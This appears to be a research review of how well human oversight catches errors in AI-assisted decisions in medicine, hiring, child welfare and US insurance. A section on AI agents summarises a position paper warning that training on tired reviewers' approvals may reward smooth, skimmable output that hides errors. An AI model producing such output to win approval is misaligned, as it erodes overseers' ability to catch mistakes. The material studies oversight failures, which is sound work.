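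Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low compliance as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals' own preferences about applicants influenced their choices equally whether they used the fair model, the generic model or no model. Oversight therefore added human bias to the fair model's recommendations without removing the bias from the unfair model's.

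It is hard to tell how many of the professionals failed to notice the bias and how many accepted it. Their pay depended on the chosen applicant's performance, and most would have earned more by following either model. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the summary from the Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, and adding checks that do not depend on individuals.

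In a University of Washington experiment, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the bias in simulated AI recommendations, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. This may be because the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, which left participants little else to base a choice on.

### Call screeners who overrode faulty scores

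*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the best-known evidence in favour of human review, studied real decisions at a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For each call, a statistical model used county records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20, and a worker decided whether the county should investigate.

A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so on some calls the worker saw a score that was too high or too low. The researchers worked out the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

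These workers had evidence of their own, because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, including some of the information that the software had miscalculated. That can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians in Biro's study also had the child's symptoms in front of them. It may matter more that the workers had to use their evidence to make a decision, with the score as one input, while the physicians received a finished reply that they only had to send. The hotline workers were also dealing with real children and could expect to answer for their decisions, whereas the physicians were in a simulation, where a mistake would harm nobody. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

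The finding is also weaker than it sounds, because a score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the model should have calculated, whether or not it was wrong about the child. Workers can also follow wrong scores less often than right ones and still miss many errors. The physicians in Chanda's study showed the same pattern. They switched to CORA's answer in 64% of cases where it could correct their mistake, and in 35% of cases where they had been right and it was wrong.

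### Why reviewers miss errors

The reviewers in these experiments were physicians who could change whatever they liked and had no real patients waiting. Although they came close to meeting the four conditions for real review, many still missed serious errors. This pattern is called automation bias, but the term doesn't explain why it happens.

Anchoring is part of the explanation. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust too little. A draft reply about stomach bugs leads reviewers to check whether the advice on fluids is sensible, when they should be asking whether the child has a stomach bug at all. Errors of omission are particularly easy to miss because there is no wrong sentence to notice.

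Attention also falls when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. But errors were more common in these experiments than in a good system. They appeared in 22% of the drafts in Biro's study, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and half of the cases in the Pakistani trial. A nurse who has approved 300 correct drafts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. Staff who check every output of a fairly reliable system may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than these experiments suggest.

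A good trigger could help with this, because reviewers who often find errors have more reason to keep looking. In the earlier example, 5% of the system's decisions were wrong, but 30% of the decisions the trigger sent to reviewers were wrong, the same share as in the mammogram study.

Time pressure is a plausible cause of missed errors, but it has less direct evidence behind it. Biro and colleagues suspect that overworked physicians eagerly adopt anything that promises relief. None of the experiments above gave some reviewers less time than others, and the Pakistani trial allowed over 12 minutes per case, far more than many services could give.

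Fluent writing may make AI errors harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this a plausible concern, but says the studies it found had not tested it directly. A pilot at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, is consistent with the concern. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that across 100 hospital admissions, residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors then flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

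### Explanations and citations

Explanations can make a wrong answer more persuasive, even though they are meant to help reviewers spot bad reasoning. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a suggested diagnosis even though the explanations contained significant errors. The Joint Research Centre's overseers were no less likely to follow the model when they could see that an applicant had gained points for being a man.

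Citations look more promising because a reviewer can check them. When physicians in Chanda's study found no support for a wrong answer, they resisted it 92% of the time. The danger comes from sources that seem relevant but do not justify the answer. A caseworker reviewing answers from an aid agency's chatbot would need to check whether a cited rule applies to the client, not just whether the document mentions asylum.

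### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If reviewers anchor on the AI's answer, they could record their own before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce overreliance on AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that users tend to dislike it.

Every physician in Chanda's study wrote down an answer before seeing CORA's, but they still changed a right answer to a wrong one in 17 of 48 cases. Committing in advance was therefore not enough to prevent these errors. It may have reduced them, but the study had no comparison group that saw CORA's answer first.

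*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium*'s summary, both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but neither was clearly better than the AI working alone. These overall scores don't show which order helps clinicians catch more of the AI's mistakes.

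Deciding first also uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, so a service could reserve this approach for escalated cases. In the ration example, the district officer could look at the two registrations and decide whether they belong to the same woman before seeing why the program flagged them.

### Second readers

The senior doctors at NYU Langone found inaccuracies in drafts that a resident had already read, which suggests that a second reader can catch errors the first missed. If two physicians each miss two-thirds of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss four-ninths of the errors. Together they would catch 56% instead of 33%, but reviewing would take twice as much physician time.

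In practice, the gain from a second reader would be smaller because people tend to miss the same errors. In Biro's study, 15 of the 20 physicians missed the child's ketoacidosis, so a random pair of them would both have missed it 55% of the time. A second reader who knows that a colleague has already approved the draft may also read it less carefully. Choosing a second reader with different knowledge, or hiding the first reader's verdict, would make the two less likely to miss the same errors.

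### Training and warnings

Every physician in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Because both groups took the course, the trial can't show whether it reduced errors. It does show that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have far more AI training than most organisations provide.

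The Joint Research Centre's warning also had too little effect. People who had just read that their model could lead them to discriminate followed it as readily as others followed a model described as fair. Reviewers learn from a general warning that some outputs are wrong, but not which ones.

### Showing how reliable each answer is

A case-by-case signal can direct a reviewer's attention to likely errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also received two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to correct their general expectations. The second was an accuracy score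 for each recommendation, which was the average of ratings from three other language models and appeared with a red, amber or green light.

The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence here that a simple change to the screen can help, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show whether the traffic light would work alone.

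The researchers had also written the errors themselves. Other language models may detect a mistake inserted into ChatGPT's answer more easily than one ChatGPT made naturally, because models with similar training data can share the same misconception. A wrong answer based on a shared misconception would get a green light, and the reviewer might trust it more than if there had been no light. A clinic could test the lights on its own system's past mistakes before adopting them.

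### What changes with repeated use

Most of these experiments capture how people respond to a system soon after they first encounter it, but reviewers may use the same one every day for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use it. Their July 2026 paper defines four effects that a trial could measure:

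- **Immediate effect:** what happens when someone uses the AI for the first time, compared with never having it.
- **Habituation effect:** how long-term users' results differ from those of first-time users.
- **Global effect:** the sum of the first two, which compares long-term use with never having the AI.
- **Skilling effect:** how people who lose the AI after long use compare with people who never had it. A negative result means they have lost skill.

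One of the paper's models represents growing automation bias. Each use makes a person more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it is right. The following invented figures apply that model to a yes-or-no decision where the AI is right 90% of the time:

| | Never had AI | First use | After long use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the AI's recommendation | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Correct decisions | 66% | 74% | 86% |
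| AI errors that the person avoids | 30% | 20% | 5% |

Accuracy improves by 8 points at first and by another 12 as the person gets used to deferring to the AI. A trial that measured only accuracy would make this growing deference look like a success. But by then the person has almost stopped catching the AI's errors, so the organisation could no longer rely on review as a safeguard. The paper also models alert fatigue, in which each mistake makes users less willing to follow the AI, and calibrated reliance, in which they gradually learn when to trust it.

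Many trials randomize, case by case, whether a person gets AI help. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give a biased estimate, because habits formed with the AI on one case carry over to the next. They instead propose a trial in which some people always have the AI, some never do, some gain access at different times and others lose it at different times. Comparing these groups lets researchers estimate all four effects.

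This design needs many participants. In one set of simulations of growing automation bias, habit could raise agreement with the AI by up to 20 percentage points, and the design estimated the global effect more accurately than the usual one only with about 175 or more decision-makers. When the rise was at most five points, it needed about 3,700. The physician experiments described above had between 20 and 72 participants. The paper proposes a way to measure habituation, but it relies on theory and simulation and has no new data on how quickly reviewers become complacent.

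### Reviewing the work of AI agents

AI agents carry out many steps by themselves, such as searching records, choosing tools and drafting a decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, argues that this makes review harder and weakens the reviewer.

The paper first argues that an agent produces plans, intermediate results and permission requests faster than a person can assess them, so people begin to approve requests without paying much attention. They also look for shortcuts. The paper cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A caseworker overseeing an agent could make a similar mistake by checking that a benefit letter follows from the calculated income, without noticing that the agent had retrieved another family's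 payslips three steps earlier.

People who only approve an agent's work get less practice at doing it themselves. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation" that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The position paper describes another risk for systems that learn from users' approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes errors harder to notice.

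The paper argues that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to how they will handle agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is still going on. It also argues that better explanations will not be enough, since reviewers have to be alert and skilled to use them. These arguments are reasonable, but the paper reports no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence on agents comes from programmers. Programmers can often run code to see whether it works, while a caseworker may not learn for months that a refusal was wrong.

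The paper's remedies include having reviewers regularly do the task without AI, moving them between tasks, planting known errors in the outputs they review and ensuring that whoever approves an output does not benefit from its approval. Several of these work even if a reviewer's judgement has already declined. Monitoring how quickly reviewers approve outputs and how often they disagree could also show when their attention is slipping. The paper warns, however, that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that managers are counting their overrides might change correct decisions to look attentive.

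## Trials and cohort studies in working clinics

Most of the reviewers in the previous section had no real patients waiting on their decisions. Studies in working clinics can follow what happens to patients, but they usually test a whole service, so it is hard to tell how much the human review contributed. One of the most complete records comes from Kenya, where the software escalates to the clinician.

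### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. The clinician makes every decision, and the software looks for mistakes and points them out.

In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to send their notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which replied with advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians used the tool in 47% of visits between July and September 2024. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that some skipped it because they felt confident about the case. Any tool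 that gives advice only on request will miss cases where the clinician is confident but wrong.

Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing after reading the AI's advice. The reviewers had safety concerns about 547 of the clinicians' original notes, and the advice led clinicians to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of these (22%). The advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted it at least partly in 67 of these (58%).

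In these figures, clinicians appear to have followed bad advice more readily than good advice, but some of the 58% is probably error that the clinician and the AI shared. Agweyu and colleagues audited the 37 most serious cases of harmful advice and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician "follows" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice requires a change of plan.

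### Alerts that nobody has to ask for

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. Whenever the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reads the record so far and returns one of three signals, on average in under three seconds:

- **Green:** no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a moderate concern, shown as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
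- **Red:** a serious concern, shown as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can acknowledge a red alert and still leave the plan unchanged.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that much depended on when the check ran. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to retract. Alert thresholds mattered too. Early versions raised red alerts for every gap in a patient's history. The requests for missing information were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed how clinicians worked too drastically. Penda relaxed that rule but kept the red alert for missing vital signs.

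Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Michigan Public, 2026). She thought he had a cold, but she got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She could have ignored the alert because it was yellow, but she checked and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

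### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 106 clinicians and 39,849 visits, although the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

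After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that, per 100 visits, diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 and treatment errors from about 57 to 49.

The physicians rated the notes without seeing the patients. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. Visits were also longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

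The colours did reflect the quality of care. This table shows how often the physicians found an error, by the last signal that AI Consult gave for the diagnosis or the treatment:

| Last signal | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

If a clinic sent only the red cases to a supervisor, the supervisor would see many real errors but would miss others. About a third of the visits that ended with a green light for treatment also contained a treatment error.

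### Alerts left in red

Penda tracked how many visits ended with at least one red signal unresolved. The software ran silently for the control group, so Penda could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen.

At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference. Penda then fixed technical problems that had delayed the alerts, appointed experienced colleagues as coaches, and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The share of such visits fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the control group. The tool reduced treatment errors by an estimated 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. The margins of error overlap, and the technical fixes came at about the same time as the coaching, so the study can't show how much the coaching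 achieved.

Clinicians can also clear a red alert by rewording the note. The reduction in treatment errors was 22% when GPT-4.1 rated the visits and 13% when physicians did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be because clinicians had learned to write notes that satisfy a language model.

Two patients died during the study in cases that Penda judged potentially preventable. One was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had access to AI Consult. The software raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and a new assessment of the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because in those early weeks the software did not reliably display red alerts or record who had acknowledged them. The other was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the control group. The software also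 flagged the danger in this case, but it ran in the background for the control group and nobody could see its alerts.

### The randomised trial

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the alerts improved patients' health. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. It counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged these events without knowing which group the patient was in.

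Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate is that AI Consult lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the trial did not show a benefit, because the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

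The adjusted result favours the AI group, but the raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, slightly worse for the AI group. A likely reason is that the trial randomised clinicians, and the two groups ended up with different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics regardless of who provides it, this imbalance could hide a benefit from the AI.

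An example with invented figures shows how:

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

Patients do better with AI at each clinic, but appear to do worse in the combined figures because three-quarters of the AI group attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. Adjustment makes the groups more comparable, but it relies on a statistical model, and this trial had only 196 failures to fit it to. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than separate estimates for each clinic would be, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

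### What clinicians did with the red alerts

A panel of Kenyan physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Only 232 responses were outright refusals, so at least 484 of the unjustified ones came from clinicians who had acted on at least part of the advice. A clinic that counted only ignored alerts would therefore miss most of the responses the panel objected to. Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial added no incentives or enforcement to make clinicians act on alerts.

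### Why better decisions may not show within 14 days

In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that the trial's reviewers found an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan in the notes were about 70% higher with AI Consult. Several things could explain why this improvement did not show up in patients' health.

Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Treatment failed in only about 2% of cases, so even a useful tool could prevent few failures. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Co-author Bilal Mateen told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, Michigan Public reports.

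Some benefits also take longer than two weeks to appear. Treating high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later, and Njeri's patient might have seemed well for all 14 days if she had sent him home.

A trial can record a treatment failure even when the care was appropriate. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received an inappropriate one. A mother whose child doesn't get an unnecessary antibiotic may think the clinic has done nothing. If she returns because the child is still coughing, that visit could count as a treatment failure.

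AI may also have influenced the control group. The first version of AI Consult had been available since 2024, and the 2025 rollout ended four days before the trial began. Clinicians who had learned from the alerts could have kept their better habits after losing access. The 2025 study found signs of such learning. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%.

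Both Penda studies compare clinicians who have AI alerts with clinicians who don't. A person made the decisions in every group, so the studies can measure the effect of giving clinicians alerts, but not the effect of adding a clinician to an AI that would otherwise decide alone.

### Nurses who screen alerts at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, a US healthcare company, has a nurse review software alerts before they reach ward staff at its 21 hospitals in Northern California. Every hour, a statistical model called the Advance Alert Monitor estimates each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours. If the risk reaches 8%, a specially trained nurse working remotely reviews the patient's record and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the physician.

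According to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the rapid-response nurse must act within three hours, and compliance has consistently exceeded 90%. The remote nurse enforces the deadline by checking that the assessment has taken place. Each hospital needs the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses, who have no regular patients.

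Kaiser showed the scores to ward staff in its two-hospital pilot. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done* reports that Kaiser removed them from the staff's screens when it expanded the programme. Kaiser did this to prevent alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many alerts stop paying attention to them.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) evaluated the programme as it reached 19 hospitals between 2016 and 2019. It compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient's condition would have triggered an alert but the hospital did not yet have the system. In the first group, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 20.4% in the second. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower in the first group (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%), which the study equates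 to about 520 deaths avoided a year.

This is a large effect, but it is for the whole programme, which gave hospitals the model, the remote nurses, round-the-clock rapid-response nurses, staff training and easier access to palliative care. Hospitals joined one after another, in an order based mostly on practical considerations, so the study was not a randomised trial. It also found no clear change in treatments or monitoring that could explain the lower mortality. Escobar therefore can't rule out that a broader change in hospital culture caused it.

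Two earlier studies make it plausible that how staff respond to an alert matters more than the prediction behind it. In a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, which Escobar cites, showing alerts to clinicians shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths. Bedoya and colleagues found no improvement from an automated early warning score that frontline nurses largely ignored. But these hospitals also used different models and treated different patients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the remote nurse. A direct test would send the same alerts straight to the ward in some hospitals and through a remote nurse in others.

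At Kaiser's threshold, the model detects 49% of deteriorations and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. The catch rate from alerts alone therefore cannot exceed 49%.

Newer studies report similar benefits. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) describes a system at 11 New Jersey hospitals that alerts rapid-response teams directly. Mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Another system, CONCERN, looks for patterns in nurses' record-keeping that suggest they are worried about a patient. *How AI Uses Nurses’ Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* (Casey, 2025) reports that a large randomised study found CONCERN predicted deterioration up to 42 hours earlier and linked the system to better survival. Both results again reflect the combined effect of the alert and the response.

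### Sepsis alerts and alert fatigue

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients need antibiotics quickly. Many US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert built into their records software. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, cites an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays in which the alert detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged for staff had sepsis.

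*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of a sepsis model's alerts in 2023. It also notes that the model had partly learned to recognise when clinicians already suspected sepsis. Such alerts arrive when staff are already acting, so staff have another reason to dismiss them.

Johns Hopkins developed a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), with nurses and intensive care doctors. The system uses machine learning and detected 82% of sepsis cases across five hospitals. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff evaluated 53% of its 31,591 alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. Even with a well-designed system, more than a quarter of alerts waited over three hours or were never evaluated. Staff confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they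 evaluated.

### Do faster responses save lives?

A study of TREWS data covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

This comparison comes closer than the Kaiser study to isolating the effect of the staff's response, because the software flagged every patient in it and staff responded differently. But response times were not randomized, and patients whose alerts got a quick answer may have differed from the rest in ways that affect survival.

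Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of overstretched care teams. A ward that is short of nurses answers alerts late, and it also gives fluids late and notices complications late. Suppose, with invented figures, that response time has no effect at all on survival, but short-staffed wards have more deaths and slower responses:

| Deaths | Alert answered quickly | Alert answered slowly |
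|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed wards | 120 of 800 (15%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Short-staffed wards | 80 of 400 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| All wards | 200 of 1,200 (16.7%) | 150 of 800 (18.8%) |

Patients who got quick answers appear 11% less likely to die, although speed made no difference within either kind of ward. The TREWS study adjusted for how ill patients were, but that would not correct for a difference in staffing.

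The patients' symptoms can have a similar effect. A man with a high fever and an infected wound has obvious sepsis, and a doctor will confirm the alert at once. An elderly woman whose only symptom is confusion is harder to diagnose, so her alert may wait while the doctor considers other causes, and she may also be more likely to die. The bias can run the other way, because staff hurry to the patients who look sickest. A patient who dies two hours after an alert has also had less time to get a confirmation than one who survives.

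Two randomised trials avoid these problems by comparing patients with and without an alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, summarises both:

- In a trial with 598 emergency patients, an early warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days instead of 22.5).
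- In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.

The first trial suggests that it helps to alert a second person whose job is to get the drug to the patient. However, the control group had neither the flag nor the message, so the trial doesn't show whether alerting the pharmacist made the difference. Evidence of this quality is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care looked at real-world outcomes.

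### One reader or two in breast screening

In breast screening, AI can also determine how much human review a case gets. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in the programme to this standard reading or to one in which AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists in the AI group could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

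Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. False alarms were about equally common. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, covered cancers found between screening rounds, including those that the readers had missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that the AI-supported system was not meaningfully worse.

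MASAI is strong evidence that a service can safely move human attention from low-risk to high-risk cases. It doesn't isolate the value of the second reader, because most mammograms in the AI group had one reader instead of two, but the readers also had AI help. That help may have more than made up for the missing reader. The trial also didn't test AI without people, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Separating the two effects would require a third group, in which two radiologists read every mammogram with AI help.

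### Skin checks without a second human read

Some English hospitals use DERM, software that assesses close-up images of skin lesions in patients referred by a family doctor for suspected cancer. If DERM classifies a lesion as harmless, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway. In one version of the service, a dermatologist checks the images before the patient is discharged, while in the other the patient can be discharged on the software's decision alone. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments and technology, conditionally recommended DERM in 2025 while hospitals collect more evidence.

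The second version departs from asymmetric authority, the rule that leaves refusals to a person. Telling patients they don't need a specialist is a kind of refusal, and a mistake could delay treatment for melanoma. Without the dermatologist's check, the hospital also has no record of disagreements with the software, and it may learn of a missed cancer only if the patient notices a change and comes back.

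Studies that compare DERM's answers with dermatologists' diagnoses or biopsies measure the software's accuracy but not what a dermatologist's second read adds, since the dermatologist may be influenced by the software's answer. A hospital could measure this by randomizing whether patients whom DERM would discharge get a second read, then checking cancer registries a year or more later. Few of these patients would have cancer, so the trial would have to be very large.

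## Review and appeal records in US health insurance

US health insurers keep records of refusals, appeals and reversals, which a hospital that relies on DERM alone does not. Insurers that sell Medicare plans must also report the totals to the government. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have a disability. The government pays doctors and hospitals directly in traditional Medicare, but in Medicare Advantage it pays private insurers to provide the cover.

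Many refusals come from *prior authorisation*, a requirement that the insurer approve a treatment in advance. KFF, a health policy research group, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that 99% of people in Medicare Advantage need it for some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy.

### From a doctor's request to an appeal

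A request can go through five steps:

1. The doctor's office sends the patient's records to the insurer, often through an online portal.
2. Software compares the records with the insurer's criteria and approves requests that clearly meet them.
3. A clinician who works for the insurer or its contractor reads the rest, and approves or refuses them.
4. After a refusal, the doctor's office can send more documents and apply again, or argue the case with a reviewer by phone.
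5. The patient or the doctor can appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the first appeal goes to the insurer that refused the request.

Authority here is asymmetric, because the software can approve a request alone but only a person can refuse one. In a survey released in 2025, 84% of commercial insurers used AI tools, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). Insurers have consistently said they don't use AI to refuse requests. While a request waits, the patient goes without the treatment unless the patient or the clinic risks having to pay for it.

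### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. It covers 13 kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. About 207,500 people in the six pilot states received at least one of these treatments in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026).

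CMS chose one technology company for each state and encouraged the companies to use AI. A clinician must review every denial. Doctors may treat a patient without requesting prior authorization, but they face a review afterwards (Axios, *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge*, 2025).

The first months went badly in several states. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that these records include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. The table combines those letters with other early accounts. The list of companies comes from the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026).

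| State | Company | Reports from early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | CMS learned in February that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter on 6 February, some for 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | The online portal missed its extended deadline of 5 February |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | A radiologist described waiting six to eight weeks for payment |
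| Texas | Cohere Health | About 62% of requests got approval at first, and 84% after physician review |
| Washington | Virtix Health | The company denied more requests than it approved in the first three months |

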